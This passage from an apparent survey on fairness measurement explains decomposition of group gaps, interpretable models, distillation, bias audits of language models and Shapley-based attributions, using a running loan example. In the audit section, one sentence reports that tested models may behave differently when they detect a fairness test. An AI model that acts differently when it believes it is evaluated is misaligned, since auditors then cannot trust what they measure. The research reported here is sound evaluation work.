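The lines cross at a BMI of 26, between the two averages. At 27, H's blood pressure is 0.4 lower than K's, and at 25 it is 0.4 higher. The unexplained part is therefore −0.4 with H as the reference and +0.4 with K. More data or a better model would estimate each counterfactual mean more accurately but would not remove this disagreement. The two means correspond to different questions, so an analyst who knew both exactly would still have to choose between them.

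It is less certain that flexible models make the problem worse. They did in the hospital data, but not in US census data on full-time workers, where Quintero and colleagues compared incomes by race, sex or birthplace within single states and industries. Linear regression gave reversals in 35 of 217 comparisons and boosted trees in 29. The researchers also prove that, after a suitable rescaling of the features, half of all possible combinations of slopes reverse the explained part. Real slopes are not spread evenly across these combinations, though. Most things that make men more likely to die in hospital also make women more likely to die, and linear regression reversed the explained part in only 11 subsets of the hospital data.

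They recommend always reporting the decomposition with both references. They reject averaging the two results because the average can hide a disagreement between them. For the heart-rate patients, the average explained part is 0.007, which looks like a small effect in one direction. When analysts report only one reference, often without saying why, readers can't tell whether the sign depends on that choice.

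### What the unexplained part can contain

The unexplained part contains the effect of everything the analyst left out, so it is not a reliable measure of discrimination, though economists have often read it as one. In an earlier version of the loan story, the officers ignored group and turned down applicants with large debts, which the table does not record. The decomposition would still leave 0.18 unexplained. An omitted feature can also hide discrimination. If applicants from B had smaller debts than applicants from A with the same income, a lender that treated debt fairly would approve the applicants from B more often, so equal approval rates would be a sign of unfairness.

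Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024), in *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, measured how much the unexplained part of the gender wage gap depends on which features are included. In a long-running US household survey, women's wages averaged 77.5% of men's. In a standard regression, women earned 88.6% as much as men with the same schooling, years of experience, industry and broad job category.

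The researchers then replaced the summary of experience with each person's full sequence of jobs. A survey is too small to train a model on so many possible careers, so they used one already trained to predict people's next jobs from about 24 million online CVs. With full histories, the ratio rose to between 90.4% and 93.4%, depending on how they adapted the model. For example, the standard regression did not capture that managers who used to be engineering technicians or computer scientists, 83% of whom are men, earn more than other managers.

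Researchers usually adapt such a model by training it to predict wages as well as possible, which can bring back the omitted-feature problem. The model compresses a career into a short list of numbers, and it may discard details that help little in predicting wages but differ sharply between men and women. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it on tasks that also involve gender or the wage difference itself. In simulations with a known answer, this gave more accurate estimates of the unexplained part than training on wages alone.

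Adding features also makes it harder to find people in both groups who match. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees in which 55% of women in the private sector had no comparable man on the ten features that best explained men's wages. The analyst can drop these women, which changes the question, or use the regression to estimate what such men would earn. A linear regression always produces an estimate, so the lack of comparable men is easy to overlook. Neumark's pooled reference avoids this estimate by using one group's own outcomes where the other group is absent, but this assumes that those people are treated fairly.

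Flachaire and Picard estimate the two parts with double machine learning, an existing technique that fits flexible models of both the outcome and group membership, and combines them so that small errors in either model have little effect on the result. The right way to combine the models depends on the reference. In Flachaire and Picard's simulations, the wrong combination gave confidence intervals that narrowed around a slightly wrong value as the sample grew.

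### What the explained part can contain

A feature may itself be the result of discrimination. In the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black and white employees with the same education had the same right to transfer, so a decomposition that included education would have explained the whole gap. The court still found the rule discriminatory, because the diploma had no bearing on the work and Black employees had been denied equal schooling.

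Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, use this case to argue that economists miss some discrimination when they hold every recorded feature equal. To test this, they had hiring managers rate three sets of CVs. The first set had distinctively white names and work experience typical of white applicants. The second had the same experience but distinctively Black names. The third had distinctively Black names and less experience, reduced to reflect the hiring discrimination that an earlier study had measured.

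The second set provides the counterfactual mean, which the researchers could measure by experiment instead of predicting. Managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first. Almost all of that difference lay between the second and third sets, which differed in experience. The difference between the first and second sets, which differed only in names, was small and not statistically significant. In a conventional decomposition, most of the gap would count as explained, although earlier discrimination had produced it. The managers still rated the third set lower even though they knew about the earlier study and how the difference in experience had arisen.

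The journal version, *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), reports different experiments with a similar result. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced Black applicants, which made it harder for these applicants to get the experience that later employers rewarded.

The dispute is about which people count as equally qualified. In the lender's case, they could be people with equal incomes, or people who would have had equal incomes if their schools had been equal. The decomposition cannot settle this because the analyst has already picked an answer by choosing the features.

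### Reading the parts as effects of a policy

A decomposition describes a pattern, but people often want to know what would happen if someone changed that pattern. Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, interpret the explained part as how much a gap would shrink if a policy gave the disadvantaged group the other group's distribution of some feature.

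In the loan example, this reading determines which reference to use. If a jobs programme gave B the same incomes as A, and the lender kept approving B's applicants at B's rates, B's approval rate would rise to 0.50 and the gap would shrink by 0.20. If incomes stayed the same but the lender applied A's rates to B, the gap would shrink by 0.18. The two effects add up to more than 0.34 because a high income makes less difference to an applicant from B once the lender treats B like A.

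This holds only if income itself affects approval. If the officers care about debt, and high earners are approved more often because they owe less, a programme that raised incomes but left debts unchanged would have no effect. Jackson and VanderWeele call causal readings "highly questionable" when the analyst has not dealt with such confounders.

They tried four hypothetical policies on survey data about Black and white men who were teenagers or young adults in 1979. The outcome was the logarithm of the men's hourly wages in 2006 or 2007. The test was one that the US armed forces use.

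| What the policy equalises | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | −0.41 | −0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood circumstances | −0.30 | −0.11 | 65% |
| Childhood circumstances and test scores | −0.41 | −0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores alone | −0.41 | −0.14 | 66% |

The second policy would achieve less than the third, despite their similar percentages, because its 65% is a share of a smaller gap. It would give poor Black children the same scores as poor white children, but would not address the higher poverty rate among Black children. Equalising years of schooling instead of test scores would have reduced the gap by only 27%. All these figures depend on the assumption that the survey's measures of family income, poverty and mothers' education capture everything about childhood that affects both test scores and wages. Jackson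 and VanderWeele doubt that they do.

Their analysis also shows why the feature-by-feature version is a risky guide to policy. In a regression that includes test scores, the term for childhood circumstances leaves out any effect childhood has on wages through test scores. If a better childhood raises scores, the term would understate what a policy aimed at childhood could achieve. A later section covers methods that follow such chains of causes.

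Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, add a source of gaps that the older method misses. They study how college graduation contributes to the income gap between people with richer and poorer parents. The groups may graduate at different rates, or gain different amounts from a degree on average. But even if both were equal, a gap could arise because the people who would gain most from a degree are more likely to get one in the richer group. Yu and Elwert measure this as

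$$\text{Cov}_a(D,\tau)-\text{Cov}_b(D,\tau)$$

where $D$ is 1 for graduates and 0 for others, $\tau$ is how much a degree would raise a person's income, and $a$ and $b$ are the richer and poorer groups. If the difference is positive, better advice about who benefits from college could narrow the income gap without any change in how many poorer students graduate.

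## Readable models fitted to data or to decisions

The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition uses a separate regression for each group. An analyst can also fit one regression to everybody, with group membership as a feature, to see how approvals depend on group and income together.

### Reading the coefficients

Let $B$ be 1 for applicants from group B and 0 for applicants from A, and let $H$ be 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. This regression reproduces the loan table exactly:

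$$\text{approval rate} = 0.4 + 0.4H - 0.2B + 0.1(H \times B)$$

The first number is the approval rate of low earners from A, for whom $H$ and $B$ are both 0. The coefficient on $H$ means that a high income adds 0.4 to the approval rate in A. The coefficient on $B$ means that low earners from B have an approval rate 0.2 below that of low earners from A. The last term, an interaction, means that a high income adds 0.1 more in B than in A, so the penalty for belonging to B is half as large for high earners as for low earners.

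The coefficient on $B$ depends on how the analyst codes income, as do the intercepts in the decomposition, and it becomes −0.1 if low income is coded as 1. It is therefore not the overall effect of group, although it is easily misread that way.

Many analysts leave the interaction out. The best-fitting regression is then

$$\text{approval rate} = 0.376 + 0.44H - 0.164B$$

The share of high earners differs by 0.4 between the groups, so this model attributes 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.176 of the gap to income and the remaining 0.164 to group. The income figure lies between the decomposition's results of 0.16 and 0.20 under its two references. But the single group coefficient averages two different penalties, so it doesn't show that low earners from B face twice the penalty that high earners from B do.

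### From coefficients to curves

A linear regression assumes that every extra year of age or hour of work has the same effect. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each coefficient with a curve:

$$g(E[Y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, and $f_{ij}$ is an optional term for a pair of features. The link function $g$ does nothing when the outcome is a number such as income. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73.

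The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM made of small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it in *InterpretML*, a free Microsoft software package. The program starts by predicting the average for everybody. It then fits a small tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, such as age, and adds a small fraction of that tree's correction to the model. It does the same with each of the other features in turn, then repeats the whole cycle many times. The sum of all the trees that used age is the age curve. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes a further step, in which the program repeats the fit on different subsamples and averages the curves, so that they depend less on which people happened to be in the data.

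A table with 30 features has 435 pairs, too many to read. After fitting a curve for each feature, the program splits both features in each pair at one point, which divides people into four boxes. It then calculates how much of the remaining error a separate correction for each box would remove, and keeps the pairs that would remove the most. An analyst who cares about the interaction between group and income should add that pair by hand, because an interaction that affects few people may not rank highly.

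In the Adult data, the age curve rises steeply between 20 and 50, so the model gives a 50-year-old a much better chance of a high income than a 20-year-old who is otherwise the same. The curve for sex has only two points, and the distance between them is the difference in log-odds between men and women who are alike on every other recorded feature. A group-by-feature term shows whether that distance changes with another feature. In the loan table, the distance between A and B is 0.98 among low earners and 0.54 among high earners, and a model without a term for group and income would use one distance for both.

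EBMs often lose little accuracy by being readable. Nori and colleagues report an AUC of 0.928 for an EBM on the Adult dataset, compared with 0.922 for XGBoost and 0.907 for logistic regression. Amsterdam chose an EBM to screen welfare applications, which a later section covers.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A curve also depends on the algorithm used to fit it. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) fitted GAMs to ten datasets with several algorithms. The average AUCs of the best four algorithms differed by less than 0.2 percentage points, but their curves often differed a lot. On the COMPAS data, a GAM made of smooth curves (AUC 0.743) showed a strong effect of race on the risk of a new arrest, while a variant of the EBM (AUC 0.745) showed almost none.

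The ordinary EBM takes the features in turn, while the greedy variant picks whichever feature reduces the error most at each step. Suppose the lender also records postcodes, and everyone in B lives in one postcode and everyone in A in another. The ordinary EBM will divide the penalty about equally between group and postcode, so the effect of group looks about half its real size. If a few clerical errors make the group column slightly less accurate, the greedy variant may assign the whole penalty to postcode. The two models make nearly the same predictions, so we cannot tell from their accuracy which division is right.

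Chang and colleagues prefer taking turns, because an analyst looking for bias will at least see an effect of race and can investigate it. They also argue that models which ignore weaker features make worse predictions for small groups. On COMPAS, the greedy version's prediction loss was 0.5% higher overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, but there were only 31 of them, and the greedy version did better for the 11 Native Americans. The evidence from the Adult data is firmer. When the researchers deleted the sex column from the ordinary EBM, the loss rose by 5.8% for the 10,771 women and by 1.5% for the men.

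The algorithm also affects which faults in the data an analyst can see. In one set of intensive-care records, missing values of a blood-oxygen measure had been filled in with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement for healthier patients, so the patients recorded at 332 had a low risk of death. The EBM's curve drops sharply at that value, while the smooth GAM blurs the drop and distorts the curve around it. A jump in a tree-based curve is a reason to check the records, but it is not always real. When Chang and colleagues made artificial outcomes in which risk changed smoothly with blood pressure, the tree-based models still showed jumps.

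Even with the same algorithm and dataset, a feature's importance can depend on the model's settings. Liyanage and Thayasivam fitted EBMs to Adult and searched for settings, such as the learning rate and tree size, that gave both accurate predictions and a small demographic parity difference. The importance of sex, measured as its average contribution to the prediction, fell from 0.437 to 0.140, and its rank among the features fell from fourth to tenth, while the AUC hardly changed. They conclude that the model now relies less on sex. It does rely less on the sex column, but the other Adult features are strong proxies for sex, so some of the effect may have moved into their curves.

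### Comparing a system's scores with what happened

Analysts can also fit a readable model, called a surrogate model, to the decisions of a system whose workings are secret. This is called distillation. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) fit two GAMs to the same people, using the same features. The mimic model predicts the system's scores, and the outcome model predicts what people went on to do. Subtracting the outcome model's curve for a feature from the mimic model's curve shows where the system assigns more or less risk than the outcomes support.

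Suppose applicants from A and B with equal incomes repay equally often. A model of repayment would then show no effect of group, while the model of approvals above has a group coefficient of −0.164. The lender could not justify that penalty as a prediction of repayment. In practice the comparison is harder, because the lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two systems whose workings were partly known. One was a simple rule for judging whether someone stopped by New York police was likely to have a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 scored stops, the mimic model recovered these points and gave zero to every other feature. The other system was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police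 had published 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex.

A flat group curve in a mimic model shows only that group adds nothing once the other features are known. If the lender's software used only postcodes, a mimic model with both postcode and group could attribute the whole effect to postcode and leave the group curve flat, even though applicants from B received lower scores. Tan and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that a flat race curve also shows whether a system is biased by race through other features.

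On COMPAS, previous offences had a similar effect in both models. But the mimic model assigned more risk to Black defendants and to women, and less to white defendants and to men, than the recorded outcomes supported. Those outcomes are arrests, which may themselves be biased. The mimic model also reproduced the COMPAS scores poorly, with a typical error of about 2 points on the 10-point scale, and a random forest did no better.

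Tan and colleagues devised a test for whether the COMPAS data lack features that the system uses. If a missing feature affects both the scores and the outcomes, the mimic and outcome models should make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, and close to zero for the three other systems studied. The race curve may therefore partly reflect features missing from the data.

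*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (Enouen, Sun and Liu, 2023) combines distillation with a randomised experiment. A blood bank had texted a random selection of 60,000 potential donors, so the researchers could measure how much a text changed the chance of a donation. The experiment randomised the texts, not the donors' characteristics. The researchers trained a neural network to choose whom to text, then fitted a GAM to its predictions. Single-feature curves captured about 90% of the variation in those predictions, and adding the highest-ranked pairs of features raised this to 98.5%.

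One of those pairs was gender and weight. The network gave it a larger role than a GAM fitted directly to the donations did. When the researchers removed the term, the ratio between the two sexes' chances of receiving a text rose from 92% to 99%, and the economic benefit stayed the same. Removing four-fifths of the age terms' effect raised the ratio between age groups from 85% to 98%, but removing all of it raised the ratio only to 95%.

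### Varying the attributes by design

When features are correlated, as group and postcode are in the loan example, no fitting method can fully separate their effects. But if the system can be run on invented applicants, the analyst can make the features uncorrelated. Social scientists have long done this in factorial survey experiments, where they describe hypothetical people, vary several characteristics independently and ask respondents to judge them. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) runs such surveys on both humans and language models.

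Suppose the lender's decisions come from software, and an analyst submits 100 invented applicants for each of the four combinations of group and income, so that group and income are unrelated. An additive regression gives 0.45 for income and −0.15 for group, the plain averages of the effects in the table. The experiment shows how the software treats applicants with the same income, but it cannot explain the whole gap of 0.34, because part of that gap comes from a difference in incomes that the experiment removes.

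Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in this way. They wrote 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa, with blanks for age, race and gender. Nine ages, five races and three genders gave 9,450 prompts. The researchers recorded the log-odds of a "yes" and fitted a mixed-effects regression:

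$$y = X\beta + Zu + \varepsilon$$

The coefficients $\beta$ give the average effect of each characteristic over all 70 questions, $u$ shows how far each question departs from that average, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The comparison person is a 60-year-old white man, so a positive coefficient means the model favours a group over him. Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when the prompt gave only a name. Because the design was balanced, simple differences between averages gave nearly the same estimates as the regression. Tamkin and colleagues did not include interactions between race and gender.

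Later studies have looked at interactions between features. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 pairings of invented freelancers and projects. An additive regression accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores, so a weighted sum of features describes Gemini's scoring well. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on average, but the weights on skills and experience varied by group, which a regression without interactions would not have shown.

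Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 language models on hiring for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often. General skills helped women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than they helped others, but listing no work experience also hurt these groups more.

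Wang and colleagues compared ten of these models with their versions from before that training. The training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. But the earlier versions hardly responded to anything in a profile. The training also increased the weights on qualifications by 235% to 352%, so disability counted for less relative to qualifications than it had before.

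In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had 18 models rate applicants for credit, jobs and rented housing from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 profiles per decision, ten times each. White men without degrees received the lowest average ratings for all three decisions. The models may penalise that particular combination, or three separate effects may just add up. Chupilkin's figures can be used to check which. The prediction below starts from the average rating for each decision and adds the separate effects of gender, race and education.

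| Decision | Women compared with men | Black compared with white | Degree compared with none | White men without degrees: predicted | White men without degrees: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | +0.53 | +0.94 | +1.54 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Hiring | +0.37 | +1.14 | +2.13 | 92.9 | 92.7 |
| Housing | +0.72 | +1.62 | +1.22 | 86.7 | 86.6 |

The predictions are almost exactly right, so there is no sign of an extra penalty for the combination.

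Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much smaller effects. They gave five recent models job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients in which only the person's name signalled race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference. The use of names may explain the contrast with Chupilkin and with Wang and colleagues, who stated race outright. Tamkin and colleagues also found smaller effects with names. The models may also behave differently when they detect a test. When asked what the obvious comparisons were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

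Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false result. In one part of the study, which used reworded instructions, Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but that subset of prompts happened to pair Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points. Randomisation prevents this kind of error only if the features are still balanced in the part of the data being analysed.

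### Predicting the protected attribute

The models so far predict an outcome from group and other features. *FairMask* (Peng, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) instead uses a decision tree or logistic regression to predict the protected attribute from the other features. The features the model uses are proxies for the protected attribute. For the Adult data, the tree shows that men are more likely to have high capital gains and long working hours.

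FairMask then uses this model as a correction, replacing each new person's recorded sex with the sex that their other features predict. A woman who works long hours may therefore enter the income model as a man. With a random forest on Adult, this reduced the demographic parity difference between men and women from 0.18 to 0.10 and left accuracy at 83%. On COMPAS, where the other features predict race weakly, the difference between racial groups fell only from 0.14 to 0.13.

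Peng and colleagues assume that a protected attribute helps prediction only because it stands in for other features, such as working hours. But on Adult, Chang and colleagues found that deleting sex raised the EBM's loss by 2.3% overall, which suggests that sex carries information the other columns do not. Peng and colleagues accept that a protected attribute may carry information that the dataset does not otherwise include, and that their explanation can then fail.

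The list also depends on which columns the analyst keeps. Before their experiments, Peng and colleagues removed the columns of Adult whose categories have no natural order, including occupation and a relationship column whose values "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex. A decision tree may also omit a proxy because another feature carries the same information, just as the greedy EBM can leave out race.

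A feature that predicts group membership, such as hair length, adds nothing to the gap if the lender ignores it. Income contributes because it differs between the groups and the lender responds to it. A tree like FairMask's would show how the groups differ but not how the lender responds.

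## Dividing a gap among features with Shapley values

An analyst can read the coefficients of a linear model or the curves of a GAM, but a neural network that scores loan applicants has nothing comparable to read. The Shapley value divides a gap among the features using only the model's outputs. Apart from sampling error, the shares add up to the whole gap.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings. Suppose a singer earns 100 a night alone, a pianist earns 60 alone, and together they earn 200. If the singer starts and the pianist joins her, each adds 100. If the pianist starts, he adds 60 and she adds 140. The Shapley value is the average of what each person adds over the two orders, so the singer gets 120 and the pianist gets 80.

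For a team $N$ of $n$ players, let $v(S)$ be what the players in a subset $S$ would earn without the others. Player $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. To explain a model, an analyst treats the features as players. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from 4 for two features to 4,096 for 12, so programs usually work with a sample of subsets.

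A quicker method is to remove one feature at a time and measure how much the gap changes. Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, do this by setting one feature's weight to zero in a neural network that gives each feature a weight. In some cases, proxies contributed more to the gap than the protected attribute. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* proposes a similar test, which compares a model's fairness before and after shuffling one column.

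Removing one feature at a time can miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose everyone in B lives in one postcode, and the lender's software rejects anyone who is from B or lives there. If the software ignored either group or postcode, it would still reject everyone in B because of the other. Neither removal changes the gap, so both features look harmless. The Shapley value gives each of them half the gap, because whichever comes first in the order accounts for all of it.

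### Sharing out the loan gap

Researchers had mostly used Shapley values to explain individual predictions or a model's accuracy. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, made the gap the quantity to share out. Their calculation amounts to

$$v(S) = E_A\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\bigr] - E_B\bigl[f(x_S, x'_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

where $f$ is the predicted probability of approval. Each applicant keeps their own values for the features in $S$, and the other features take the values of a person drawn at random from the whole dataset. If $S$ is empty, both groups get the same average prediction and $v$ is zero. If $S$ contains every feature, $v$ is the demographic parity difference, provided that the lender approves people at random with the predicted probabilities. A feature's share is its fairness Shapley value.

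For the loan example, $f$ can be the four approval rates in the table. If applicants keep their income but are randomly assigned to group A or B with equal probability, high earners have an average approval rate of 0.75 and low earners 0.30. The average is then 0.57 for applicants originally in A and 0.39 for those originally in B, so income alone gives a gap of 0.18.

If applicants keep their group but have their incomes redrawn from the pooled 200 applicants, of whom 40% are high earners, the two groups' averages are 0.56 and 0.40. Group alone therefore gives a gap of 0.16, while both features together give 0.34. Income adds 0.18 whether it comes first or second, and group adds 0.16 either way, so these are their Shapley values.

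These shares are also the averages of the two Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder splits, in which income explained 0.16 or 0.20 depending on the reference group. When the calculation fills in groups at random, it applies an equal mixture of A's and B's approval rates to everyone, so the income share falls halfway between those two results.

If the groups differ in size, the mixture is no longer equal, but the shares stay the same. With 900 applicants from A and 100 from B, and the same approval rates and proportions of high earners, income alone would give 0.164 and group alone 0.144, which add up to only 0.308. Averaging over the two orders splits the missing 0.032 equally, so the shares are again 0.18 and 0.16.

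The method also works for gaps in error rates. To explain a gap in true positive rates, Begley and colleagues compare only people whose true label is favourable.

### Shares in the Adult data

Begley and colleagues trained a neural network on 12 features of the Adult data and calculated each feature's share of the network's accuracy and of the gap between men and women. Marital status contributed the most to accuracy and was also a major source of the gap. A developer who dropped it would probably lose accuracy, and she could not determine from the shares whether that loss would be worthwhile.

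They then corrected the network by training a second one and adding its output to the first's. Shapley values are additive across models, so a feature's share in the corrected model is its share in the original plus its share in the correction. The correction removed some of the accuracy that came from sex, marital status and the relationship column.

In the corrected model, marital status and most other features still contributed to a gap, while sex and relationship contributed almost exactly as much in the opposite direction. The corrected model was therefore using sex to offset marital status, much as a separate cut-off for women would. A developer who looked only at the corrected gap would not know this, and it could matter where the law restricts the use of sex.

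In another experiment, they continued training the original network with a penalty for changing its prediction when a person's recorded sex was switched. The new model no longer used sex, and sex's share of the gap fell to zero. But the total gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the shares of marital status and relationship rose. The two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people and were equally accurate.

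Begley and colleagues correctly conclude that a developer can hide the role of one feature but cannot reduce the sum of the shares without reducing the gap. This offers limited protection, since an auditor could get the same sum by subtracting one group's average prediction from the other's. Someone who looked only at the share for sex would still be misled.

### Simulated loans with planted errors

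In real data, nobody knows the correct shares. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the documentation of a free software package for Shapley values, therefore uses 10,000 simulated loan applicants, about half of them women. Four hidden factors, such as stability of income and restraint in spending, determine who defaults. The model's inputs are job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments, which reflect those factors imperfectly. Sex has no effect on who actually defaults, so any large gap in predicted risk between men and women must come from an error in the data or the model.

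The software divides each applicant's prediction among the features, then compares each feature's average contribution for women and men. Because Shapley values are additive, this is equivalent to Begley and colleagues' method, except that the simulation measures risk in log-odds instead of probabilities.

| Planted error | Gap in predicted risk | Where the shares place it |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nowhere |
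| Women's incomes under-reported | Women look riskier | Reported income |
| Women's late payments under-reported | Women look safer | Late payments |
| Women's defaults under-reported | None | Nowhere |
| The same, with a shopping score that differs by sex | Women look safer | Shopping score |
| Women's defaults and job histories under-reported, with the shopping score | None measurable | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |
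| The same, with sex as a feature | Women look safer | Sex and job history, in opposite directions |

The method located the planted errors in the features but did worse with errors in the labels. When some of the women's defaults were missing from the records, the model showed no gap, because none of its four columns differed by sex and it could not learn a separate pattern for women. Adding the shopping score let it learn one, but the shares then pointed to that score, which contained no error.

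The last row shows the proposed remedy, which is to include sex in the model. The shopping score's share then moved to sex, while job history's share did not change. SHAP interprets the part that moved as label bias and the part that stayed as an error in a feature. This is reasonable in a simulation where men and women default equally often. In real data, a share for sex could also reflect an actual difference in default rates that the other columns do not capture. A model that includes sex could also learn to adjust for women's under-reported job histories, which would add to the share for sex.

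The lender also can't tell from the shares whether a difference in the data is real or an error. Reported income would have the same kind of share whether women really earned less or their incomes were under-reported, but the lender should correct the column only if they were under-reported.

### Adding interactions

Engineers have long used sensitivity analysis to find which inputs matter most to a complicated computer model. Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis*, apply it to protected attributes. Their main tools are four Sobol' indices, which measure how much of the variance in a model's output comes from a given input. The four differ in whether they count influence through correlated features and whether they count interactions.

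Two of the four are easy to calculate for the lender:

$$\frac{\text{Var}\bigl(E[f \mid \text{group}]\bigr)}{\text{Var}(f)} = \frac{0.0289}{0.0681} = 0.42 \qquad \frac{E\bigl[\text{Var}(f \mid \text{income})\bigr]}{\text{Var}(f)} = \frac{0.0061}{0.0681} = 0.09$$

Knowing an applicant's group accounts for 42% of the variance in approval rates, partly because group carries information about income. Among people with the same income, group accounts for only 9% of the total variance. Bénesse and colleagues call influence that passes through another feature a "bouncing" contribution. In the Adult data, they found that sex has a good deal of this influence. (For that analysis they used related indices that compare whole distributions instead of variances.)

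A Sobol' index also has no sign. If the lender favoured B over A by 0.34, rather than A over B, the variance between groups would be the same. The indices show that group matters, but they cannot divide a gap into parts that widen it and parts that narrow it.

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, use variances to produce signed shares, with separate shares for combinations of features. If a group's approval rate is $p$, the variance of its yes-or-no decisions is $p(1-p)$. The approval rate is therefore the variance divided by $1-p$, and the gap is a difference between two scaled variances. If $V_{A,S}$ is the part of the variance within A that comes from the feature or combination $S$, the fairness influence function is

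$$w_S = \frac{V_{A,S}}{1-p_A} - \frac{V_{B,S}}{1-p_B}$$

In one test, a simulated decision tree granted health insurance based on fitness and income, without using age. It approved 69.5% of young people and 16.5% of elderly people, a gap of 0.53. The method attributed 0.355 of the gap to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to the combination of the two. These add up to 0.508, slightly less than the gap, because the method estimates each part.

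On COMPAS, they explained why a logistic regression predicted reoffending more often for non-white defendants than for white ones, a gap of 0.174. Previous offences contributed 0.100. Sex and age contributed almost nothing separately but −0.077 in combination. This breakdown is more detailed than a list of single features, but it is hard to use because the combinations too small to list individually added up to 0.096, nearly as much as previous offences.

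Ghosh and colleagues also report that their shares add up to the gap much more accurately than SHAP's. For logistic regression on Adult, the typical error was 0.011 for their method and 2.751 for SHAP. A gap in approval rates cannot exceed 1, so the SHAP shares were probably in log-odds, and much of SHAP's error may come from comparing different units. With decision trees, SHAP was more accurate on all four datasets.

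Relying on variance within groups can also miss a feature's influence. Suppose everyone in A had a high income, everyone in B had a low one, and the lender approved exactly the high earners. Decisions would not vary within either group, so the method would attribute nothing to income. Ghosh and colleagues interpret such a case as one where the protected attribute alone is responsible, even though this lender based its decisions only on income.

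### Shares for groups

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, treat the groups themselves as players before they turn to the features. The quantity to share out is a rate for the whole population, such as the approval rate, divided by the rate a random classifier would achieve. With two groups, the shares are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(AB) + v(A) - v(B)\bigr], \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(AB) + v(B) - v(A)\bigr]$$

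The lender approves 47% of all applicants. Relative to a random classifier that approves half, $v(AB)$ is 0.94, $v(A)$ is 1.28 and $v(B)$ is 0.60, so A's share is 0.81 and B's is 0.13.

Subtracting one formula from the other leaves $v(A)-v(B)$, so the shares are equal exactly when the two groups have the same rate. Equal shares mean demographic parity if the rate is the approval rate, and equalised odds if the shares are equal for both the true and false positive rates. This is close to restating the definitions. The researchers then do something more useful by dividing each group's share among the features and testing whether a feature contributes significantly more to one group than to the other.

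They applied this to the Adult data with a model that used only age, education, working hours and marital status. The gap was in true positive rates, the share of high earners the model correctly identified. They divided the gap among the features using several rules. One alternative to the Shapley value is the equal surplus rule, which assigns each feature the gap it produces on its own and splits the remainder equally.

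| Feature | Men's share minus women's, Shapley | Men's share minus women's, equal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.430 | +0.817 |
| Education | +0.067 | −0.152 |
| Working hours | +0.281 | +0.218 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 |

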